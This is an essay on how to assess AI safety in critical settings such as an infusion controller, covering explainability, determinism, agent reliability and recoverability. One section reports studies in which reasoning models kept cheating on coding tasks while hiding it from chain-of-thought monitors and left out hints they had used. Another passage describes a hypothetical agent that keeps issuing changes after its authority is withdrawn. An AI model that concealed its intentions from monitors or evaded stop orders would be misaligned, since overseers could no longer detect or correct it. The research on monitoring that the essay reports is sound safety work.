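According to *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, nuclear plant operators must likewise understand what their safety systems can and cannot do, and what happens if those systems fail. The report distinguishes understanding why a product took an action from understanding it well enough to predict what it will do on a given input. At the time, neither was feasible for most commercial AI products. This distinction bears on the claim that the hospital must know the controller's reasons. The hospital needs a prediction of how often the controller will do harm, and knowing its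 reasons is only one possible basis for that prediction.

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case against requiring reasons in 2019. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that researchers still cannot explain why lithium stabilises mood. In both cases doctors relied on evidence that the drug helped. In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) calls London's argument the best objection to his own view that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI.

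A plausible mechanism can also mislead. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) quotes two examples from the debate. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, but the drugs increased deaths from irregular heartbeats.

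London therefore wants medical AI to be tested like other treatments, preferably in randomised trials. Such a trial assigns the treatment by chance, so on average the groups are alike in age, severity of illness and every other factor, including those nobody has thought of. The hospital could randomly assign patients to the controller or to a nurse who doses by hand, then compare the number of strokes. A clear difference would be evidence about the controller even if nobody understood its software.

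This reply works better for common outcomes than for rare ones. A modest trial might show that the controller keeps blood pressure steadier than nurses do. But randomly assigning patients does not reduce the roughly 300,000 fault-free hours the hospital needs to show that serious injuries are rare enough.

Grote also argues that trial results carry over less well for software than for drugs. A drug is the same substance in every hospital, and if its trial included all the relevant kinds of patient, doctors often expect similar effects elsewhere. A learned model, however, can perform much worse in another hospital in the same city. Grote cites a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert eye doctors during training. In a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor.

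Performance can also change within one hospital. Besides data drift, *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* describes *concept drift*, a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcomes. Suppose the intensive care unit starts giving patients more fluid before the pressure-raising drug. The same low reading may now call for less of the drug than it did in the training records, so the controller would give too much even though its inputs look familiar. *High Time for Pathology AI* reports that Vela and colleagues found declining performance in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations from several fields, but warns that this is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will get worse. In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World* (2025), the US medical regulator, the FDA, asked the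 public how to detect and manage such changes but did not propose any rules.

So evidence from a trial of the controller goes out of date, but this doesn't show that the hospital must see inside the software. A simple dosing formula that every nurse understood would also give too much of the drug after the change in fluid treatment. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. They think that whether results carry over depends on the quality of the model and its training data, which assessors can judge from records of its development. They add that a wrong output can come with a sensible-looking explanation.

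Chan replies to London that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which factors went into the decision, and would notice if a patient were unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen respond that a doctor can also compare a patient with the people in a model's training data. This comparison works if the doctor knows which characteristics matter. Ramanathan and Trayanova (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist*, explain that deep-learning models for heart traces often rely on features that no clinician can see in the trace, and that it is hard to predict how the models will behave when the recording equipment or the patients change. A patient may therefore match the training data in age, sex and diagnosis but differ in a feature that affects the dose.

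*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* rejects the comparison with drugs for a different reason. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways that their users have to control. The infusion controller is more like an X-ray machine than a pill in this respect, since the nurse has to recognise and respond to sensor faults. But the nurse can learn the common failures from records and training, without following the model's calculations.

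The claim that the hospital must know the system's reasons is therefore too strong. The hospital needs some justification for extending the test results, but it could get one by running a trial on its own ward, freezing the software, watching for drift and fitting a guard. An opaque system can still be assessed, though the work is slower and the conclusions are narrower. Barrett and colleagues suggest that decision makers write down what they do not understand about a system and whether it matters, which seems more realistic than requiring complete understanding.

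The infusion controller remains a hard case even for people who accept opaque AI. Blackman and Veerapen defend opaque AI mainly as an aid to clinicians. They find the case against *autonomous* opaque systems compelling, on grounds of rights and fair procedure rather than accuracy. A doctor decides whether to prescribe lithium to each patient, but the controller changes the infusion rate all night without anyone approving each change.

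### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Explanations and displays reduce harm at the bedside only if they help staff notice errors. Most of the well-known experiments on this date from before 2025 and tested systems much simpler than current language models.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Both groups saw the same predictions, but only one saw how the model weighted features such as floor area. Participants who saw the weights of a model with few features were better at working out what it would predict. However, seeing a model's weights made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. Grote warns that explanations could similarly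 add to clinicians' mental load and lead to more errors.

Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. They judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, which can worsen *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

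Medical training does not seem to remove the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when the advice came with an explanation. That difference was small enough to be due to chance.

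Displays for operators have produced better results. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studied people directing unmanned vehicles with a planning program that recommended one of two plans and was sometimes wrong. The simplest display showed the plans, a fuller one added the program's reasoning, and the fullest also showed its projected outcomes and uncertainty. People made better choices with the fuller displays, without taking longer or having a heavier workload.

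The difference may be because these operators could check the program's reasoning against what they knew about the mission. The same may hold for the nurse. If the controller's screen shows that the rate went up because the pressure fell, the nurse can check the pressure with an arm cuff. If the screen instead attributes 25% of the decision to the patient's age, the nurse can't tell whether that percentage is right. The studies did not test this directly, but a hospital could do so by introducing sensor faults in a training room and counting how many the nurses catch with each version of the screen.

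### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The infusion controller outputs only a rate, so it has no chain of thought, but a hospital might one day use a language model that reads a patient's notes and sets the rate. Assessors could then search the model's chain of thought for signs of trouble, such as a plan to ignore a dose limit or a remark that the patient is probably simulated (evaluation awareness). *Monitorability* is how well a person or another AI model can detect misbehaviour by reading a chain of thought.

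In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught much more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. But when they penalised the model during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it often kept cheating without mentioning it. Training a model to produce acceptable reasoning may therefore remove the evidence that a monitor needs to detect cheating.

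A chain of thought can also be incomplete without any such training. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave models test questions with hints about the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. Alarming text in a chain of thought is therefore a good reason to investigate, but its absence is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

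Monitorability can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. An assessor who found the reasoning of an earlier OpenAI model informative would have to check again before relying on Astra's.

Researchers in *interpretability* also study a model's internal calculations directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced the steps by which one of Anthropic's models arrived at its answers, and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Such work can uncover particular defects and show testers where to look for more. Hospitals cannot yet use it to put an upper bound on how often a model will cause harm, because an assessor who understands a quarter of the cases cannot assume the rest are similar.

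### What Article 13 requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act sets out what the provider of a high-risk AI system must disclose to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. If the infusion controller counts as high-risk, its manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, the manufacturer will have to make the controller transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It will also have to supply instructions that cover:

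- the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people, the input data it needs, and relevant information about its training and test data;
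- where applicable, any technical features that help to explain its output, and information that helps the deployer interpret it;
- changes to the system that the provider planned and assessed in advance;
- the measures for human oversight under Article 14;
- the computing resources it needs, its expected lifetime, and its maintenance, including software updates;
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs.

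Most of these items are records. Article 13 does not require anyone to understand the model's internal workings, and it requires information about explanations only where the system can provide it. The emphasis on records is reasonable given the experiments on explanations. The hospital can use the records to compare its own patients with those in the tests, and to see whether an update has made an old trial irrelevant.

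The disclosures are still only as good as the manufacturer's testing. The hospital should ask how many patients in the tests had a condition such as an internal bleed, and for how many hours the controller treated them.

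## Why repeatable behaviour is not always predictable

Test records show what the illustrative infusion controller has done. If its software is deterministic, the hospital also knows that the controller will do the same again whenever it receives the same input in the same internal state. But the hospital wants to know how the controller will behave with new patients, whose readings will never exactly match those in the test records.

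### Four properties that can come apart

People often confuse determinism with three other properties:

- *Repeatability*: how closely the results agree when people run a system again under conditions they have made as similar as they can.
- *Predictability*: how well an observer can say in advance what the system will do, or how often it will do it.
- *Robustness*: how well the system keeps working when its input or surroundings change slightly.

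Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, emphasises that determinism is a property of models rather than of physical systems, and that it depends on how people define the inputs and the behaviour. If the infusion controller uses the last ten minutes of pressure readings, for example, two patients with the same pressure now may get different rates. This looks random if the input is defined as the current reading alone, but not if it includes all ten minutes.

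*Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) argues that the philosopher Karl Popper confused determinism with prediction, because he defined a deterministic system as one whose future states people can predict. Bertrand Russell required only that the earlier data fix the later state, whether or not anyone can work it out. *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* gives the example of a clock in a locked drawer, which runs as regularly as before even though nobody can see what time it shows.

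A simple railway interlock, which stops signals from sending trains onto conflicting routes, is both deterministic and predictable. If it has ten on-off inputs and no memory, engineers can check all 1,024 combinations and know what it will do in every case.

A system can also be deterministic and soon become unpredictable. Take a number between 0 and 1 and apply this rule over and over:

x → 4x(1 − x)

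Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, and so on, with no chance involved. But a second sequence that starts one millionth higher soon goes its own way:

| Step | Start at 0.300000 | Start at 0.300001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

The gap doubles at each step on average, so measuring the starting value ten times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only three or four steps. Mathematicians call this behaviour *chaos*. *Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) explains that until the 19th century scientists tacitly assumed that if they roughly knew a system's present state, they could roughly predict its future. A 1963 paper by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz completed the case against this assumption, which fails for most systems.

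Chaotic systems can still be predictable on average, as *Deterministic Dynamics and Chaos* (2011) explains. For almost every starting value, a third of the numbers this rule produces will be below 0.25 in the long run. This kind of prediction may be enough for a hospital that wants to know how often a controller will do harm but does not need to know when.

Radioactive decay is random but has a well-known rate. An atom of caesium-137 may decay in the next second or in a hundred years, and no measurement of the atom would reveal which. Yet half of any large sample decays in about thirty years. Out of a million atoms, 500,000 will then be left, give or take a thousand.

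A language model *agent* is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, such as a web browser or a booking system. It is usually neither deterministic nor predictable on a new kind of task, because it may take different steps at each attempt and nobody has yet measured how often it fails.

Hospitals have long treated cancer with radioactive sources. The atoms in these sources decay at random, but doctors can time the dose because they know the rate of decay. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, therefore goes too far when he claims in an opinion article for Military Times that nobody has previously used explicitly probabilistic and nondeterministic systems where the stakes are high. Agents are a newer problem because nobody knows their failure rate as reliably as doctors know the rate of radioactive decay.

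### What determinism gives an assessor

Suppose a certain series of pressure readings makes the infusion controller set a dangerous rate. If the controller is deterministic, a single test with those readings will reveal the fault. If it makes the mistake at random on 1% of attempts, a single test will miss it 99 times out of 100. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 attempts without a mistake to be 95% confident that the chance of a mistake on that series is below 1%. Determinism also makes updates easier to check, because if a saved test gives a new result, the update caused the change.

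Engineers can also replay faults and reconstruct accidents, provided they have recorded everything that affects the output, which may include the order and timing of events. Many programs consist of parts that run at the same time and exchange messages. Lohstroh, Menard and colleagues (2021) point out in *Toward a Lingua Franca for Deterministic Concurrent Systems* that unless developers constrain these exchanges, such programs may behave in unintended ways and are harder to test rigorously. For example, a nurse might enter a rate by hand just as the infusion controller computes a new one. If the pump uses the rate in whichever message arrives last, the same two messages can produce different doses. Testers might run this case a thousand times and only see the messages arrive in the harmless order.

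The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, caused six overdose accidents, three of them fatal. One of its software faults appeared only when the operator corrected the treatment settings very quickly, so staff who entered the same settings at normal speed saw nothing wrong.

Assessors may also need to know the longest time a system can take to respond. arc42, a guide for software architects, distinguishes *functional* determinism, which concerns outputs, from *temporal* determinism, which means responding within stated time limits. A program could compute the same rate every time but take a tenth of a second on one occasion and ten seconds on another. To bound the delay, engineers find the longest path through the program and the longest time each step can take. This is fairly easy for the infusion controller if its neural network does the same number of multiplications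 for every reading. It is harder for a language model with no limit on how much it writes, because it may write ten words or ten thousand before it answers.

Aviation authorities rely on determinism when they certify software. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard for airborne software, DO-178C, requires deterministic behaviour and extensive testing to verify that flight-critical software gives consistent outputs. DO-178C sorts software into five levels by how much damage a failure could do. Developers of the more critical software must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At the highest level, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

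A deterministic program that passes one of these tests will pass it again on every later flight in which the same situation arises, whereas a pass by a nondeterministic program is evidence about only one run. Repeatable tests matter even more in aviation because, as Butler and Finelli showed, no realistic amount of testing can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours. Under DO-178C, developers show that they specified, built and checked their software as carefully as the danger requires, rather than measuring its failure rate.

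### What determinism does not give

Engineers could check every input to the interlock. They cannot do this for the infusion controller, because its ten minutes of readings can form more combinations than anyone could test. They can draw conclusions about the untested combinations only if the controller is robust as well as deterministic, meaning that similar readings lead to similar doses.

Neural networks often lack this robustness. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) cites "one pixel attacks", in which changing a single pixel of an image makes the network give a wrong answer. The network can still be deterministic, always giving one answer for the original image and another for the altered one.

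A network that engineers have stopped training can still be statistically predictable. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, suggests dividing the inputs into bands, testing the fixed network many times in each, and estimating each band's probability of failure. For the controller, engineers could estimate one probability for low pressures and another for high ones. They could run many tests because testing software doesn't wear out physical parts. The test readings would still have to represent the hospital's patients.

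Determinism also undermines a common form of *redundancy*, the use of several components so that the system survives the failure of one. Suppose a hospital installs three copies of the infusion controller and lets them vote on the rate. Each copy sets a dangerous rate on one reading in 1,000. If the copies failed independently, the chance that at least two would be wrong on the same reading would be about

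3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 in a million

But if the copies are deterministic, are in the same state and receive the same readings, they all make the same mistake at the same moment. The vote is then unanimous and wrong, so the chance of a dangerous rate is still one in 1,000, more than 300 times the calculated figure.

The software on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, failed in a way that was repeatable but not predicted. The rocket's two navigation units ran the same software, and a number too large for it to handle shut down the back-up unit and, a fraction of a second later, the main one. The rocket then veered off course and broke up.

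Valiaveedu therefore argues that engineers should treat AI as a dependent failure mode instead of assuming that copies fail independently. Identical copies still protect against a burnt-out chip, and copies with separate sensors protect against one drifting sensor, but neither arrangement protects against a flaw in the model they share. Every hospital that uses the same version also has the same flaw. Differently designed versions offer more protection, though even they are likely to fail together on difficult inputs, as Bloomfield and Rushby warned about pairs of AI systems.

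### Why a language model can vary with sampling switched off

A language model writes its answer one *token*, or fragment of text, at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Users of some models can set the *temperature* to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. Even then, the same question often gets different answers, although in theory it should always get the same one.

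The variation begins with the way computers add. They usually store numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps only a limited number of digits. In the common version with about sixteen digits, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the steps:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change a 21-digit number, so it is lost. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1. Rounding differences inside a language model are usually far smaller than this, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks higher, and every later token depends on that choice.

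This does not explain why the order changes from one run to the next. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, rejects the common explanation that a graphics chip does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. On such a chip, multiplying the same two tables of numbers a thousand times gives exactly the same result each time, and the calculations that produce a language model's answer generally do not depend on which part finishes first.

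The researchers trace the variation to the other users. A server handles requests in batches to save time, and it divides up the additions differently depending on the batch size, which varies with the number of people using the server. As expected from Lee's account, the server is deterministic if the input includes everybody's requests, but not from the perspective of one user, who cannot see the others' requests.

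To measure the effect, the researchers gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

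When they changed the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the size of the batch, all 1,000 answers came out identical. The fix slows the server. In a separate test on a smaller model, the server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers in normal mode, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for another program that runs language models. One test gave 18 different outputs in 50 trials in normal mode, while every test gave just one in deterministic mode.

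Engineers can therefore remove this source of variation if they control the server. A hospital that buys access to a model from an outside company usually can't, and some providers of reasoning models do not let users set the temperature at all. Even with the fix, a different chip or software version may produce different results. The fix also doesn't ensure that the answers are right. If a language model set infusion rates, it could give the same dangerous rate 1,000 times out of 1,000, then a safe one after a doctor reworded a line in the patient's notes.

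### Measuring consistency in AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues measured how much agents vary. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. One set, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require searching the web, using files and reasoning through several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used the 26 tasks that earlier work had found free of errors. Each agent tried each task five times, at temperature zero where that setting was available.

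Their measure of *outcome consistency* depends on p, the share of attempts at a task that succeed:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1 on that task. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the agent fails consistently. The researchers average the scores over all the tasks. With only five attempts, the scores are somewhat high, since an agent whose success depended on a coin toss would average about 0.2 instead of zero.

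Princeton's online *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists outcome consistency scores between 0.55 and 0.87. The least accurate agent, which completed 16.7% of its tasks, scored 0.80, while one that completed 71.1% scored 0.71. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

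Consistent failure can be useful to an assessor. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their tasks. The first always succeeds on the same tasks, so its users can find out which ones they are and avoid giving it the rest. The second has a 60% chance of success on every task, so its users cannot make it dependable by choosing its tasks.

To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after every task how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. *Calibration* is high when confidence matches the success rate, for example when an agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. *Discrimination* is the chance that the agent gave a higher rating to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. Calibration ranged from 0.36 to 0.93 and has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination ranged only from 0.54 to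 0.75, and the most accurate agent in the table, which completed 80.0% of tasks, had one of the two lowest scores. An agent like this may estimate its overall success rate well but be unable to tell which tasks it failed.

This is a narrower kind of predictability than a hospital needs. The agents rated themselves after they had finished, when a wrong dose would already have reached the patient. The rating could still serve as a warning in some settings, such as when a doctor sees it before signing a prescription that an agent drafted.

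The researchers also tested robustness. They reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data and made some of the software tools fail. Most agents coped well with the technical faults, but many did worse after a harmless change of wording, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". Overall, the researchers found only small gains in reliability over two years in which accuracy rose steadily. They caution that they used only two sets of tasks and one software set-up for each, so agents may do better or worse elsewhere. Five attempts are also too few to reveal much about rare failures. An agent that succeeds on all five could still fail on more than 40% of further attempts.

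### Does an assessor need determinism?

Determinism alone does not make a system assessable. The infusion controller could always respond the same way to the same readings without anyone knowing how often patients would produce the readings that lead to a dangerous infusion rate.

Determinism is also not strictly necessary for assessing safety. Doctors can assess the dose from a radioactive source even though each decay is random, and the rule of three treats failures as chance events. Even a claim that something will never happen does not require determinism, because engineers can sometimes prove that a random output stays within safe limits. An assessor needs a stable failure rate or a proven limit on the output, and a random system can have either.

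Determinism greatly reduces an assessor's work, as the difference between one test and 300 shows. It helps most in components simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. Valiaveedu recommends running a deterministic guard, called "Guardian Angel", alongside a complex AI system and switching to it when the risk rises. The hospital would gain more from such a guard than from making the learned software always give the same answer to the same input.

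## Which harms can be stopped, contained or repaired

Even a controller that meets the hospital's target will now and then set a dangerous rate, and the hospital needs to know what its staff can still do for the patient. That is the question of recoverability, and a complete recovery has five steps:

- *detect* the fault;
- *stop* the harmful action;
- *contain* the effects so that they don't spread;
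- *restore* the service that people depend on;
- *repair* the damage, or compensate the people who suffered it.

Stopping a harm, containing it and repairing it are separate steps, and people can succeed at one and fail at the next. Suppose a company lets a language model agent pay its invoices, and the agent starts paying suppliers twice. An accountant notices after forty duplicate payments and switches the agent off, which prevents new ones. But the bank has sent only twenty-five of the forty, and it will send the other fifteen overnight unless somebody cancels them. Even if the accountant cancels them, the company can't pay its genuine invoices until someone takes over the work by hand. Twenty-four of the suppliers who were paid twice return the money, but the other has gone bankrupt and never will.

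Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term *action amplification* for the way a small error becomes more serious when a model can use tools. For example, an agent that misreads an invoice can move money because of the error, whereas a chatbot would only write a wrong sentence. They propose automating low-risk actions, asking a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and verifying high-risk ones through an independent channel. The paper is a perspective article without new experiments, but the proposal suits payments well because a check can catch an error before the bank sends the money, and trying to recover the money afterwards may fail.

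A system is also harder to stop when it has delegated work. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, describes a hypothetical case in which an operator withdraws a military logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but another software agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service. The article therefore argues that a stop order should reach every delegated process and queued job, and that records the AI cannot alter should confirm that it has.

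The steps don't always happen in order. If the bank caps its daily payouts, it contains the loss before anyone has noticed a problem. In *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water supply, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) recommend *bounded deployment*. This means limiting in advance what an AI system may do, what it can connect to and how far its mistakes can spread. In one of their scenarios, an AI assistant gives power grid operators bad advice, and other software then reuses the same wrong information, so correcting the assistant would not remove the copies.

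If the illustrative infusion controller gives an overdose, a nurse who notices can switch the pump to manual control, but the drug already in the patient's blood keeps acting for a while. If a faulty software update caused the overdose, the patients in the unit's other twenty-nine beds remain in danger until somebody traces the cause.

### Repairing the system and repairing the harm

Engineers consider a system recovered when it works again, regardless of what happened to the people who depended on it. If the infusion controller's software crashes, restarts and resumes correct dosing, the service log will record a full recovery even if the patient had a stroke in the meantime. Conversely, the hospital might scrap the controller after a fault while the patient recovers completely under a nurse's care.

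A harm is *reversible* if the victim can be restored to roughly their earlier condition, as when a supplier sends back a duplicate payment or a brief dip in blood pressure leaves no trace. Otherwise it is *irreversible*. Death is the clearest case. Disclosing a secret is another, since nobody can make the people who read it forget it. Some irreversible harms are *compensable*, meaning that money or other help can make up for part of the loss. Compensation after a stroke may pay for years of care, but it doesn't restore the patient's speech.

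A reversible harm can become irreversible if it goes unnoticed. Low blood pressure is usually reversible at first, but if it lasts, it can permanently damage the kidneys. Faster detection can prevent that damage, which is a reason to judge a harm together with the arrangements for noticing it.

Liability law mostly provides compensation. In *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union*, Solaiman and Malik (2024) examined two EU proposals, an AI Liability Directive and a revised directive on defective products. They argue that such rules offer patients some redress but come too late, because they apply only after harm has occurred. The European Commission has since withdrawn the first proposal, and the EU adopted the second in 2024. Liability can still prevent harm indirectly, because a manufacturer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid causing it.

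### Fault tolerance, resilience and controllability

Three established engineering terms overlap with recoverability. A system has *fault tolerance* if it keeps working despite a fault. If the infusion controller had three pressure sensors and always used the middle reading, one of them could drift without affecting the dose, and the nurse would have nothing to recover from. Recoverability matters when faults exceed what the system can tolerate, for example when two of the sensors drift together.

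*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes resilience as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to disturbances, so recovery is only one part of it. A hospital that learns from a fatal overdose and protects its later patients is resilient in this sense, even though it cannot undo the death.

*Controllability* is narrower, because it covers only the time before harm occurs. Carmakers use the term in ISO 26262, the safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition as the ability to avoid a specified harm "through the timely reactions of the driver". According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), engineers assume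 an average driver in suitable condition with standard training. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains that engineers also count other people on the road who could prevent the accident, such as a cyclist with room to swerve.

Engineers rate every hazardous event on three scales:

- *severity*, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries);
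- *exposure*, from E0 to E4, according to how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous;
- *controllability*, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

They then assign the event an *automotive safety integrity level*, or ASIL, which determines how strictly they must develop and test the function. As *On the Application of ISO 26262* explains, they can find the level by adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is below 7 or any class is 0, ordinary quality management is enough.

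If a fault could kill (S3) in a very common driving situation (E4), its level depends entirely on controllability. The percentages below come from the guidance in the standard's annex.

| Class | Drivers who can avoid the harm | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | under 90% | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |

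*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists an airbag that inflates without a crash as rated D, because no driver can do anything about it. It lists a failure of the brake lights as B and a failure of the rear lights on both sides as A.

Engineers make this assessment as if the function had no internal safety mechanisms. They can't use such a mechanism to lower the rating, because the rating determines how reliable the mechanism has to be. They do take into account drivers' ability to avoid harm, which can offset severity. If exposure is E4 for both, a fatal hazard that nearly every driver can avoid gets the same rating (B) as a hazard that nobody can control but that causes only light injuries (S1). This offset is reasonable if the estimate of what drivers can do is sound, but overestimating their ability is dangerous.

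A driverless car can't get credit for a driver's ability to prevent harm. *On the Application of ISO 26262* notes that once a car drives itself for at least part of the journey, its controllability rating generally rises to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), because the person inside may be blind, disabled or untrained. Shinde and colleagues propose a replacement called *transferability*, the car's ability to hand over to a fallback mechanism and reach a safe condition in time, without creating new hazards. They offer it as a supplement for standards bodies to consider. Engineers would measure how often the fallback succeeds for a stated kind of fault under stated operating conditions, instead of how many drivers would cope.

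### When stopping is safe

A train can usually be made safe by stopping it, and engineers design its brakes to come on by themselves if they lose air pressure. An aircraft in flight can't stop. Its crew needs working controls until it has landed, so its engineers have to provide enough duplicate equipment to keep it flying after a fault. Shinde and colleagues distinguish three designs:

- a *fail-safe* system goes straight to a safe state, such as standstill;
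- a *fail-degraded* system keeps working with reduced performance, like a car that slows down and pulls onto the hard shoulder;
- a *fail-operational* system keeps working at full performance, because a duplicate takes over.

A safe state, such as a standstill, is safe only in suitable surroundings. It may be safer for a burning train to leave a tunnel before it stops, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway risks a collision. Moving to the safe state can also cause harm. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

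A fallback that engineers designed may be unavailable on the road. Shinde and colleagues ask engineers to compare the class of fallback they designed, from T0 (best) to T3 (none that works), with the class their test evidence supports in each situation. If a car is designed to pull over reliably (T1) but can often only stop in its lane (T2) because the shoulder is blocked, the engineers must qualify their claim, collect more evidence or exclude such roads. A gap of two or more classes makes the claim invalid for those conditions unless the engineers change the design or the conditions.

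The infusion controller cannot safely stop the pump, and holding the last rate is no safer if that rate was wrong. A doctor could instead choose a moderate fixed rate for each patient in advance, for the pump to use whenever the controller fails. This rate would not adjust to the patient's changing needs, but it might keep the patient out of danger until the nurse arrives. This is a fail-degraded design, and its safety depends on how long the patient can tolerate an imperfect dose.

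Software agents can lack a safe state too. An agent that moves patient records to a new database and stops halfway may leave some records in both places and others in neither. Its designers can prevent this by making the move a single transaction, which the database either completes or cancels. They cannot do the same for an email the agent has already sent.

### What recovery costs to keep ready

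Hospitals and companies have to prepare for recovery before anything fails, and this takes resources. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) draws on 40 interviews with 35 people who regulated, developed or used AI in English healthcare. Some of them worried about *failure cascades*, in which a problem spreads through a system of care faster than anyone can intervene. They pointed out that hospitals redesign their work around an AI system, for example by giving patients scan results in seconds instead of weeks. If that system breaks down or its maker goes out of business, the hospital cannot simply replace it with another, and the delays spread to every department that relied on quick results.

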